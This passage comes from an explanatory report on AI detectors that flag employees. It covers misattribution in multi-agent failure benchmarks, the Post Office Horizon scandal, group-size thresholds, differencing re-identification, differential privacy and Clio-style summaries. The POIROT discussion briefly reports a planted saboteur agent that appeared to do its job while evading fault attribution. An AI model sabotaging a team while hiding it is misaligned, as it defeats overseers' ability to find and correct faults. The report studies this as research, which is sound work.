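| Who&When in October 2026, longer logs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Who&When in October 2026, longer logs, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The 82.1% figure is less reliable than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 28 longer logs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92%. All the longer logs also come from one system, in which the web-browsing agent makes the most decisive errors, so a model could score fairly well on them by blaming that agent every time.

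Two other papers give reasons for caution about such scores. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on 126 of the shorter Who&When failures. The best method found the decisive step in 45% of them, against 12% for random guessing, and the researchers point out that a thin record and a weak method produce the same low score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reran the original whole-log method with a small open model. Its accuracy came close to the published figures but was not clearly better than that of a rule based only on a step's position in the log.

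### When experts disagree about the culprit

People find the task hard too. TraceElephant's annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed their verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own verdicts. They spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, nearly half an hour each.

Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts, asked to mark every step they considered a cause of a failure, differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that models scored badly on earlier tests largely because those tests accepted only one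 answer. If competent people can disagree about who caused a failure, a report that names one person hides that disagreement.

The answer also depends on which rule is chosen for assigning a failure. Who&When assigns it to the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. TraceElephant assigns it to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. For the leaking pump, the Who&When rule might identify the engineer who left the seal off the product sheet, while the TraceElephant rule might identify the manager who approved Dana's quotes. Neither rule necessarily identifies Dana, although hers is the only name on the emails.

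### Late steps and conspicuous suspects

The mistakes in these tests are systematic. In one of TraceElephant's three systems, the model found the right step in 52% of failures that began late in the log but only 8% of those that began early. An early planning error may cause no visible trouble until another agent acts on it.

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, found the same tendency by planting faults in two teams of agents, one for children's rehabilitation and one for financial trading. A single language model acted as judge, and the researchers repeated the test with three models. When the fault was in the "doctor" agent, which worked at the start of the rehabilitation team's process, the judge fully identified the source in only 3 of 180 trials. It usually chose an agent later in the process or reported no fault.

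In the trading team, the judge named the agent that analyzes companies' finances in 146 of 255 trials where the fault lay elsewhere, probably because that agent's data had an odd but harmless feature. A salesperson with an unusual writing style, or with more email than anyone else, could attract suspicion in the same way. The planted saboteur that seemed to be doing its job was almost impossible to find. Even when the agents pooled their votes, they identified it in only 3 of 51 runs.

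The same researchers tested whether discussion helps. When each agent reviewed its own conduct and then voted privately on the culprit, the combined vote was more accurate than the single judge in all nine comparisons. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy fell by an average of 12.9 percentage points, because they tended to settle on the same suspect, often the wrong one. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the result is a reason to let them examine the evidence before they see whom the AI named.

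Tracing an error also means distinguishing the agent that introduced it from the agents that passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. The paper's method first estimates which earlier message each agent relied on, then checks whether the agent used it faithfully. Over 1,228 failed runs, it found the decisive step more often than a single reading of the log did, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the dataset. Knowing who relied on whom gave mixed results by itself. The improvement came from checking what each agent did with the information. A firm would have to make the same check before deciding whether Dana dropped the warning or never received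 it.

### How far agents resemble employees

Agents in these systems divide up work, rely on one another's messages and pass mistakes along, as employees do. The resemblance is close enough to show which errors to expect, but not to estimate how often misattribution would happen in a firm.

The benchmarks are easier than a workplace in some ways. Every log comes from a task that really failed, so the model can't accuse an agent when nothing went wrong. Each message carries the correct name of the agent that wrote it, which removes the problem of shared accounts and borrowed mailboxes. TraceElephant's records also include everything an agent received, whereas Dana may have had a phone call or a conversation with the director that isn't in the records. Researchers can also rerun part of a failed task to test a suspicion, which isn't possible with a sale. Doing so raised TraceElephant's step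 accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

In other respects, attribution is easier in the workplace. Most emails come from the owner of the account, and the detector has to identify who sent a quote, not which of 100 steps made a project fail. Employees can also explain themselves, and a two-minute conversation may settle a case that reading alone could not. Misattribution is therefore probably rarer for a simple email rule than in the benchmarks, but it could be at least as common for a decision that passed through several departments.

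### From 72 correct flags to 61 correct names

Suppose that 85% of the detector's correct flags are attributed to the right person, an invented figure that is higher than any result in the table. About 61 of the 72 correct flags then name the right person, and 11 name someone else. The manager still has a list of 168 people, of whom 61, or 36%, did what the report attributes to them. When the report names the wrong person, the one who left out the warning may go unnoticed.

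Perfect attribution would only bring the share of correct names back to the earlier 43%, because the 96 false positives would still outnumber them. If the firm first limits the check to the 400 staff who sold a product with a known defect, the list has 88 names, of which 61, or about 70%, are correct. Misattribution accounts for 11 of the 27 wrong names, so it then deserves nearly as much attention as the detector's false positives.

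If a fifth of the 61 were following a superior's instructions, only about 49 people, or 29% of the original list, broke the commitment by their own choice.

A report on teams avoids some of these mistakes. The colleague who covers Dana's inbox probably also works in Team 14, so the team's count stays right even when the name is wrong. Who&When offers some support for this. In the longer logs, all three methods Zhang and colleagues tested identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about single cases. But such totals are reliable only if the wrong names are spread across many people or agents. The judge that kept naming the trading team's financial analyst would have put that agent at or near the top of any ranking, and more data would not have corrected the error.

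### The Post Office Horizon case

A British case that involved no AI most clearly shows the harm that naming the wrong people can do. Subpostmasters run local post office branches under contract. From 1999, the Post Office had them use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to repay the shortfall.

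Faults in Horizon created shortfalls when no money was missing. Because one person answered for each branch, each false shortfall pointed to a named person. More than 1,000 people were falsely accused of taking money, according to The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025). Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000. The Independent reports that the convictions ran from 1999 to 2015. Many more people never went to court but used their savings to cover losses that did not exist.

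#### What the accusations did

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025), from a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, covers the human impact and redress. The harms included prison, bankruptcy, divorce and abuse from the public. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and 10 of them had attempted it.

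The inquiry also reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result. According to the website Post Office Scandal, this number comes from the Post Office's reply when Williams asked how many such deaths it knew of. The Post Office named six former subpostmasters and seven other people who had worked in branches or for the Post Office. Its information came from compensation claims and press monitoring, so it may have missed some deaths. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least seven.

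#### Why people believed the accusations

For most of the period, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, so Horizon's figures looked like neutral evidence. Subpostmasters could hardly prove a fault because they had no access to Fujitsu's code or fault records. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, although it was the supposed victim.

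Subpostmasters faced the system one at a time, and many have testified that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else had such problems. Seen alone, each shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty or carelessness. Errors had appeared as early as 1996, before the national rollout, according to the law firm Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026). An organization has little reason to look for false positives it gains from, and the firm argues that the Post Office kept the money it recovered and did not ask why the numbers failed to add up.

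The accusations stood for years despite public challenges. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015, the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants investigating Horizon, and it later spent more than £100 million fighting subpostmasters in court, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts. A group of 555 subpostmasters took their case to the High Court, which found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed many of the remaining convictions in 2024.

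A quarterly values report is much less serious than a criminal prosecution, and most employers would begin with a conversation. But in both cases, a system produces a name with each finding, the organization trusts the system, and the accused person can't inspect it. The Post Office also had no figure for how often Horizon was wrong, and a firm would have no such figure for its detector if nobody had checked any flags by hand.

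#### Redress in 2026

Correcting the record has taken far longer than making the accusations. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. There are many times more claimants than there were prosecutions, so most of the people harmed were never in the public cases.

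The 555 people who brought the High Court case have also waited. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records final settlements for 492 of them. The other 63 still had none more than six years after they won. Of these, 35 were never convicted and 28 had their convictions overturned. Part of the delay came from how the Post Office handled claims. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* quotes the inquiry's criticism of an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" in many cases.

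In June 2026, a committee of MPs told ministers to clear the outstanding shortfall claims by the end of the year, but the government said it might not settle all claims in 2026. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* also reports the committee chair's complaint that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute or when. In October, the government announced independent reviews for people who had received no fixed offer because of a lack of evidence, or who had accepted one that undervalued their claim. The scheme for overturned convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. A separate scheme for family members is expected to start processing claims in early 2027.

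Some accusations still await review. With the Post Office's support, the UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July slow progress in reviewing those cases.

### Whether clearing someone repairs the damage

Hyde writes that for many subpostmasters, the ordeal continued after the courts began to quash convictions, because they then had to prove their losses to the organization that had accused them. Legal costs and payments to the investors who had funded the court case took much of the early settlements.

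In a survey published in 2024, the psychologist Bethany Growns and colleagues found clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress in about two thirds of 101 people whom the Post Office had wrongly accused or convicted. The survey can't separate the effects of the accusation from those of prison, debt or the long fight for redress. People with worse experiences may also have been more willing to take part.

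Fewer studies cover employees outside the Post Office. Carolyn Hoyle and colleagues at the University of Oxford interviewed teachers, carers and other workers who said they had faced false accusations of abuse. Many described lost careers, poor health and damaged relationships that lasted after the case had ended. The group was small, and an accusation of abuse carries far more stigma than one about a missing pump warning. No study appears to have followed employees after a workplace AI wrongly named them.

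Experiments help explain why a correction may not be enough. Jeff Kukucka and colleagues gave hiring professionals job applications that were identical apart from the applicant's criminal history. The professionals wanted to contact more references for an exonerated applicant than for one who had never been convicted, and they offered the exonerated applicant lower pay. Emily Thorson, a political scientist, found that false claims about politicians continued to lower people's opinion of them even after people accepted that the claims were untrue. These findings suggest that a manager could accept that the flag was an error and still trust Dana a little less, although both settings were artificial and a manager who has worked with her for years has much else to judge her by.

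Deleting a false flag from the firm's database is therefore only part of the remedy, because people who read the list will remember the name. It is much easier to check each flag before anyone else sees it. At the Who&When experts' pace, reviewing all 168 flags would take about 77 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time, though a fair check would also include a conversation with each person on the list.

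## Minimum group sizes and what they leak

A false flag does less harm if nobody reads a name beside it, which is one reason to show managers only group results. But a group result hides its members only if the group is large enough. Most workplace analytics tools therefore set a minimum group size and show no results for smaller groups. If the minimum is five, a team of four gets no result.

### The idea behind the threshold

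Computer scientists call the formal version of this idea k-anonymity. Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, considered how a hospital or bank could share records about individuals with researchers. A release is k-anonymous if each person's record is identical to those of at least k − 1 other people in every field that a reader could match with outside information, such as age or postcode.

Sweeney combined two ways to achieve this. Generalization replaces a value with a less specific one, such as an exact age with "30 to 40". Suppression withholds a value. Suppose the invented firm has a table listing each employee's team, job and flag. Dana Reyes is the only account manager in Team 14, so k is 1 for her. Her department has 30 account managers, so if the firm replaces team with department in the table, k rises to 30.

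A minimum group size applies the idea behind k-anonymity to totals by requiring each total to cover at least k people. But k-anonymity is a property of a whole release, while a simple threshold checks one result at a time, so it can miss what a reader could learn by comparing several. The mathematics also doesn't determine what k should be.

### Current settings

Microsoft sells three of the tools in the table below. Viva Insights analyzes working patterns from emails, meetings and chats; the Copilot Dashboard tracks how staff use Microsoft's AI assistant; and Viva Glint runs employee surveys. Qualtrics is a rival survey company. None of these tools checks for departures from a code of conduct, but a firm building a values report would probably borrow their minimum group sizes.

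| Tool | Minimum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Viva Insights | Set by the administrator, at least 5 | Charts in its Power BI templates, and group comparisons for leaders and managers in Outlook and Teams |
| Copilot Dashboard | 10 by default, at least 5 | Group figures on the adoption and impact pages |
| Viva Glint, scores | 5 by default, 3 at the lowest for confidential surveys | Average scores, with a matching minimum for response rates |
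| Viva Glint, comments | 10 by default | Written comments |
| Qualtrics | 5 by default | Scores and comments |

The Viva Insights row comes from Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, and the dashboard row comes from Microsoft's guide for administrators. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* gives Glint's defaults, and *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* gives the lower limit. Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)* gives its default.

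Glint's minimum of ten for comments applies to the number of people who answered the survey, so if ten people respond and only one writes a comment, the manager can read it. A higher minimum for comments than for scores makes sense because a comment can reveal its author through style or subject, which a score can't.

Minimum group sizes can change quickly. Microsoft cut the Copilot Dashboard's default minimum from 25 to 10 in April 2024, according to *MC788977* (2024), a notice to administrators. Microsoft also removed the minimum for whole-company figures.

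Some outputs have no minimum group size. Microsoft's *Team insights* describes a card that shows a manager's last and next one-to-one meetings, even if the manager has only one direct report. This is harmless because the manager takes part in those meetings. Glint lets an administrator make some surveys identifiable, and the minimum for its always-on surveys can then be as low as one.

### Subtracting one result from another

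Differencing means working out a hidden figure by subtracting one visible result from another. Suppose a group of twelve has three flags for the quarter. Dana moves to another department, the firm reruns the same quarter's report with the current staff list, and the group now has eleven people and two flags. Both reports meet a minimum group size of ten, but together they reveal that Dana had a flag. If the later report covered a new quarter, the inference would be weaker, because the missing flag might have been someone else's.

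Nobody has to leave for differencing to work. Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide* gives an example in which 23 people answer a Glint survey and their average score is 73. Amy's team of ten and Mike's team of seven both average 76. Five people respond on Michelle's team and one on Dave's. The threshold hides Dave's result, but if Glint displayed Michelle's, anyone could calculate it. Suppose her team's average were 70:

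Dave's team = (23 × 73) − (10 × 76) − (7 × 76) − (5 × 70) = 37

Glint therefore hides Michelle's score as well. By default, it keeps hiding the next smallest group until the hidden groups contain at least two respondents in total. If two people on Dave's team had answered, Michelle's score would appear, because a reader could work out only the average of their two answers.

This protection is weaker for a values report, which counts flags instead of averaging scores. Glint's scores in the example are rounded to whole numbers, so the 37 could be off by as much as 22 points. Flag counts aren't rounded, so the subtraction is exact. If a hidden pair has two flags between them, both people are exposed. If they have one, either of them may feel sure whose it is, perhaps wrongly, since the flag could be false.

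Glint also makes an exception when the next group has at least 400 respondents, keeping its score visible even though a smaller group is hidden. This is reasonable for averages, because one person among 401 can move an average on a 100-point scale by only about a quarter of a point, which rounding will usually hide. But subtracting counts can reveal one person's flags in a group of any size. If 401 people have 30 flags in total and 400 of them have 29, the remaining person has one.

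An organization chart gives readers more chances to work out a small group's result by subtraction, because each manager's result can include the teams below. In one example from Qualtrics' *Enhanced Confidentiality for Org Hierarchies (EX)*, a unit and the small team under it have six responses together. A "direct reports only" view shows that five belong to the unit itself, so the small team has one. Qualtrics lets an administrator set the smallest difference that a reader may see. In another example, eight people answer and five of them are in a sub-team, which leaves three direct reports. A setting of four hides the sub-team, but a setting of two leaves it visible, so a reader can calculate the three direct reports' result.

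Filters can isolate one person in the same way. Suppose the firm's northern sales office has 40 people and six flags. A manager filters for staff with more than a year's service and gets 39 people with five flags. The office's one newcomer must have the sixth flag. Glint can block filters that would isolate a hidden group, but an administrator has to turn this option on.

The number of possible subtractions grows quickly as a tool offers more filters. With ten departments, five types of job, four offices and four length-of-service bands, the firm has 800 combinations for 2,000 staff, an average of 2.5 people in each. The threshold will hide most of these groups but still show the larger ones that contain them. To prevent subtraction, the system would have to track what each reader has seen and block any result that would reveal a hidden group. Two managers could still get around this by comparing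 their screens. The other approach is to add random noise to every count.

### Five flags out of five

A team of five meets a minimum group size of five, but if the report shows that all five members have flags, it exposes each of them without readers having to subtract one count from another.

Researchers call this a homogeneity attack. Lecture slides from Duke University illustrate it with a table of patients grouped by postcode, age and nationality. Every group has four people, so the table is 4-anonymous. But all four people aged 30 to 40 in one area have cancer, so anyone who knows that Bob is in that group also knows his diagnosis. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, explains that re-identification does harm through the sensitive fact that someone learns. Finding a person in a US voter list is easy, because the names are public by law, but it reveals little.

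To deal with such groups, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues proposed in *ℓ-diversity* that each group must also contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive fact. For a diagnosis, ℓ might be three or four. A flag is only yes or no, so ℓ can't be higher than two, and the simplest form of the rule requires just one flagged and one unflagged person in each group.

This rule is weak. A team of ten with nine flagged members passes it, although a reader who guesses that any one member has a flag will be right nine times out of ten. A stricter rule might hide any team in which more than half the members have flags. But a shared cause, such as a bad quoting template, is most likely in those teams, so the stricter rule would remove some of the most useful results.

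Hiding such teams can also expose them. If the tool blanks a large team only when everyone in it has a flag, readers can infer from the blank that everyone was flagged. To prevent this, the tool would also have to blank teams with no flags. At the firm, about 83 of the 200 teams would have no flags even if all the teams behaved alike, so blanking them would remove about two fifths of the report.

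ℓ-diversity also can't account for everything a reader already knows. A team of ten with one flag is diverse enough for the rule. If the report adds that the flag concerns a pump, and only Dana sells pumps, her colleagues will know whose it is. The firm can reduce this risk by leaving the product out of the team report and giving it in a separate report on products for the whole company.

### When a team's result points to its manager

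The threshold sets how many people's messages must go into a result, but the result may reflect on someone else. Glint's examples identify teams by their managers, as in "Ana Bowman's team", so a list of 200 such teams also names 200 managers, with a number beside each.

Sometimes the manager deserves the attention. If a manager told the team to leave out the warning, the team's rate is better evidence about the manager than about any one salesperson. But the manager may have inherited the template or taken over the team last week, and in a team of ten the rate is mostly statistical noise. A report that names no salesperson can still falsely accuse the manager, and the accusation will be harder to answer because the report never states what the manager did.

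Pressure can also pass from the manager to the team. A manager with a bad number will want to know whose flags produced it, and can quickly ask everyone in a group of five. German courts have considered when figures for a small group amount to monitoring each member. A larger minimum group size slows this search but doesn't protect the manager, who is still one person however large the team is.

### Who disappears from the report

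A drawback of thresholds is that they hide the results of small groups. In one example from Glint's documentation, a company's Executives department has only one respondent. Glint hides that department's score, and also hides the Support department's score so that no one can work out the Executives score by subtraction. In another example, Glint hides the score of a team of 350 to protect one respondent on a different team.

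Managers of small teams can receive results for the wider organization instead, but those may reveal little about their own team. With a default minimum of ten, every team of ten at the firm would be visible until one person left. A four-person legal team would never appear separately, even if all four regularly ignored the code of conduct.

A minimum group size is meant to protect staff from their leaders, but it can also protect the leaders, because the most senior groups are often the smallest. Suppose the firm reports by grade and its top grade has four people. A minimum of five or ten would leave out their results, while those of several hundred account managers would appear every quarter.

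The detector makes the imbalance worse. When the sales director told the team to say nothing about the leaking seal, the detector flagged the salespeople for leaving the warning out of their emails. It didn't flag the director, who sent no quotes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the rule about warnings doesn't check the director's decision. The firm would need a separate rule for people who approve or change what customers are told, and that group could be so small that reporting on it would identify its members.

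There is a good reason to hide the lone executive's survey score, which is that the executive answered on a promise of confidentiality, like everyone else. The case for hiding decisions that executives make on the firm's behalf is weaker, because they didn't share those in confidence and the decisions affect many more people. But a mistaken flag can harm an executive too, and with only four people in the top grade, readers can easily work out who was flagged.

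A firm can recover some of the missing information without naming anyone by reporting on roles across the whole company, such as everyone who approves quotes. That group might have 200 members, including people whose own departments are too small to report on separately. But this works only for roles that many people share, because a title like "sales director" identifies the person if the company has only one.

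Pooling several quarters protects people less than it seems to. Four executives over four quarters provide 16 quarterly results, but they are still four people, so a minimum of ten should hide their results. Glint counts respondents instead of comments for the same reason. Pooling makes it harder to connect a flag with a particular week or sale, and it adds people if someone new takes over a post, but a problem from January may not be reported until December.

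The firm could also pool similar groups. If each of its ten departments has a leadership group of four, a combined report covers 40 people and meets every threshold in the table. It might show that three of the 40 approved quotes without a warning. If all three were in one department, readers couldn't tell, and the other nine leadership groups would also be under suspicion.

Minimum group sizes don't work for the chief executive, because only one person holds that job. A report on that person's decisions is a named report even if it is labeled as aggregated, so the firm can decide only whether to make it and who should read it.

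### The Productivity Score dispute of 2020

In 2020, Microsoft had to remove users' names from Productivity Score, a workplace report. The report scored each organization from 0 to 800, with up to 100 points in each of eight categories, including communication, meetings and teamwork. The preview version also showed users' names with their actions over a 28-day period.

Millman reported in *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash* that employers could see individual data in Productivity Score by default. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a Vienna research institute, pointed out on Twitter that a manager could see how many days an employee had sent emails or used chat. Privacy experts called the product a workplace surveillance tool.

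Microsoft responded within about a week by removing the names and limiting five of the categories (communications, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility) to totals for the whole organization. It also promised to make the interface clearer and said the product "was never designed to score individual users", though that intention had made little difference while the product displayed their names.

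The other three categories covered the condition of apps, networks and devices. They had no user names but kept device identifiers because IT staff need them to fix faults. Most office laptops have one regular user, so anyone with the equipment list could probably match many of those identifiers to people. That is a smaller risk than a named list of who sends emails.

### Exports with one row per employee

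Microsoft has since introduced reports that contain data on individuals without their names. One is an export from the Copilot Dashboard, which replaces each name with a hashed ID, a code generated from some identifying detail. A preview was due to begin in December 2025. Microsoft's *MC1173208* (2026), a notice to administrators, set the general release for September 2026 and included a reminder that the export is on by default.

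The file has one row per person per week for the past six months. According to Microsoft's guide to the export, each row contains dozens of measures, such as how many emails the person sent with Copilot's help and how many meetings Copilot summarized for them. It also gives the person's organization within the company and, if the employer has supplied it, their job function.

Other exports follow the same pattern. Microsoft's *MC1222978* describes one with a row per person per day, over 28 days. Another covers employees' use of AI agents, and Microsoft's *MC1288531* (2026) scheduled its general release for November 2026. In June, Microsoft's *RM562648* (2026) listed a version of the Copilot export with identifiable rows. It was planned for August, and an administrator would have to turn it on.

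Microsoft calls the exports without names "de-identified", but removing names doesn't aggregate the data. An aggregated report might give one figure for 30 account managers, while the export gives 30 separate histories of 26 weekly rows each, with the code linking each person's rows. The dashboard's minimum of ten applies to its group figures. The export requires the company to have at least 50 licenses, but that doesn't determine how many people share a department and job.

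Suppose a reader wants to find Dana in the firm's file and knows she is one of 30 account managers in her department. She was on vacation for a week in August, and four of the 30 have no activity that week. She was also off sick for a week in October, and only one of those four has no activity then. The reader now has Dana's code and can look up everything else she did with Copilot for six months.

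Such matches are easy because two people rarely have the same long history. Even if each row recorded only whether someone had used Copilot that week, 26 weeks would allow about 67 million patterns, and the firm has 2,000 staff. Real patterns vary much less, since many people use Copilot every week or never. But the file also has dozens of other measures, so k is probably 1 for almost anyone who uses Copilot regularly.

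Access rules reduce the risk, because the people most likely to remember Dana's sick week are managers who can see only their own team's data, and they can't download the file. Senior leaders, their delegates, analysts and administrators with access to the whole company's data can download it, and only company policy stops them from sending it to her manager.

Employees have little control over this. If an administrator has enabled the option, employees can keep their email and meeting patterns out of Viva Insights' row-level data, but the opt-out doesn't apply to Copilot usage. Microsoft states that Viva Insights is not designed for evaluating or monitoring employees, but as with Productivity Score, what an employer can do with the data depends on what the file contains.

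Data at this level can show an analyst whether the same people keep using Copilot or whether new users replace those who give up, which a weekly total can't show. In a values report, rows for individuals would show whether 72 flags in each of two quarters belonged to the same people. But if the firm exported its detector's results this way, with a department and job beside each code, someone who knew a few facts about the 168 flagged people could identify most of them, including the 96 who kept the commitment.

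## Differential privacy and machine-written summaries

Subtracting one count from another reveals a person's flag only if both counts are exact. If the firm adds a little random noise to every count, a difference between two counts may come from the noise. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a report is likely to contain, and this limit determines how much noise the firm must add.

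### What epsilon means

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the usual definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, M is the procedure that turns records into a report, E is any set of possible reports, and Pr means probability. If that one record is Dana Reyes's, no report can be more than e^ε times as likely with her data as without it, and vice versa. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures, and a simple count doesn't need it.

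Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller epsilon protects more. Suppose a colleague knows everyone else's flags and thinks there is a 4% chance that Dana has one. The table shows how far a noisy count could raise that suspicion:

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest suspicion after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 148 | 86% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

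A firm could truthfully advertise differential privacy with an epsilon of 10 while promising Dana almost no protection. The mathematics doesn't determine the right epsilon, so a claim of differential privacy means little until the firm publishes its epsilon.

### A noisy count for ten people and for 200

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the limit. It adds random noise to each count, drawn from a symmetric distribution that peaks at zero. The likelihood of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so at an epsilon of 1, each additional flag of distance from zero divides the likelihood by about 2.7.

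Suppose Team 14 has three flags, including Dana's, and the report gives the count as 3.4, so the noise was 0.4. If Dana had no flag, the true count would be two and the noise would have to be 1.4, which is 2.7 times less likely. No reported number can change the odds that Dana has a flag by more than that factor.

The standard deviation of the noise, its typical size, is √2/ε, or about 1.4 flags at an epsilon of 1. It is the same for a group of any size, so it matters far more in a small one:

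| Group | People | Noise in the flagged share | Standard error of the corrected rate, before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 10 | 14 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Department | 200 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Whole firm | 2,000 | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

The noise barely affects the figures that were good enough to use. It ruins the team figures, but those were almost useless already. At this epsilon, the noise stays below 2 points only in groups of at least 71 people, far more than the minimum of five or ten in most workplace tools.

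Publishing the team figures anyway would do harm, because the noise alone would add two or more flags to the counts for about 14 of the 200 teams.

### How repeated reports spend the privacy budget

Each report about the same person reveals a little more, and the epsilons add up. Four quarterly reports at an epsilon of 1 come to 4 for the year, which raises the allowed factor from 2.7 to 55. A firm's privacy budget is the total epsilon it is willing to allow.

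Privacy losses don't add up across separate groups. Dana belongs to only one team, so the firm can publish counts for all 200 teams with a total epsilon of 1. But if it also publishes counts by department, role and office, Dana appears in four tables a quarter, or 16 a year. To keep the year's total at 1, each table would get an epsilon of one sixteenth, and the noise would grow to about 23 flags, or 11 percentage points for a department of 200.

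Further calculations on a noisy count cause no additional privacy loss, because they don't use the records again. The firm can therefore apply the Rogan-Gladen correction or add team counts together. But if it adds 20 noisy team counts to get a department's total, the total has noise of about 6 flags, compared with 1.4 if the firm had counted the department directly.

A dashboard can waste the privacy budget by accident. If it drew new noise whenever a manager refreshed the page, the average count over 100 refreshes would be off by only about 0.14 flags, and the true count would be obvious. The firm should draw the noise once for each count and store the result.

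The total also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single order, Dana's six pump orders together have six times the epsilon of one order, and a factor of 2.7 becomes 403. A guarantee for employees should cover everything one person did in the period, and preferably in the whole year, because people who rely on the phone will use it every quarter.

### What the guarantee leaves open

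Suppose the report shows that about 60% of a department of 200 left out warnings. A reader may think that Dana, who works there, probably left them out too. Differential privacy permits this inference, because the figure would be nearly the same without her data. It limits what a reader can learn from Dana's own record, but the reader can still draw conclusions about her from a true pattern among her colleagues.

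Readers can therefore blame a department as a group, and its head along with it. The noise also doesn't remove the detector's false positives, which a noisy report will spread as effectively as an exact one.

The guarantee also covers only what the firm publishes, not any list of names that remains inside the system.

### What Microsoft promises for Viva

Microsoft's privacy page for Viva claims that with differential privacy, individuals "can never be identified" from the metrics that managers and leaders see. Differential privacy can't guarantee that. It limits how much a reader can learn, and the limit depends on the value of epsilon, which the page doesn't give.

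A technical article from Microsoft is more carefully worded in one place, where it says that nobody can establish an individual's activity with certainty. But it doesn't give an epsilon either, or explain how the product limits repeated reports. A notice at the top says the article is for the legacy Workplace Analytics app and does not reflect the updated Viva Insights platform.

The privacy page has no such notice, but it may also be old, since it lists Skype for Business as a data source and Microsoft closed the online version of that service in 2021. A firm that uses Viva Insights today can rely on its minimum group size, but should treat its differential privacy as unconfirmed until Microsoft publishes an epsilon for the current product.

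### How Clio summarizes private conversations

Counts can show that quotes for one pump often lack a warning, but a manager will also want to know what those quotes have in common. An AI can describe this in prose, though a detail may identify one person.

The best-documented method comes from Anthropic, which built a system called Clio to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its stages, which could carry over to sales messages like this:

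| Stage | In Clio | At the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A model answers a question about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. | A model describes how each order handled the known defect, without names. |
| Clustering | Software turns the answers into numbers and groups similar ones. | Orders that used the same renewal template end up together. |
| Minimum size | Clio drops groups with too few accounts or too few conversations. | The system drops groups with too few employees, however many messages they sent. |
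| Summary | A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. | "Renewal quotes for pumps had no space for defects." |
| Audit | A model reads the descriptions and removes any with private information. | A model removes any description that fits only a few employees. |

Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad subject to a narrow one. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

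They also measured how much private information remained after each step in 5,000 conversations. A model scored the text from 1, for text that could identify one person, to 5, for text that could identify nobody. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries. No final description scored below 4.

The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But the researchers made the private examples by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions. A model that finds a name or an address may still miss an ordinary fact that happens to identify someone.

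### Why a firm is harder to protect than a chatbot's users

A score of 3 is acceptable on Clio's scale and means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. The invented firm has 2,000 staff, so a description that revealed only where someone worked could get that score. A score of 4 means a reader would need a lot of extra context to identify someone, and Dana's colleagues have that context. The firm would need a stricter scale, based on what colleagues know.

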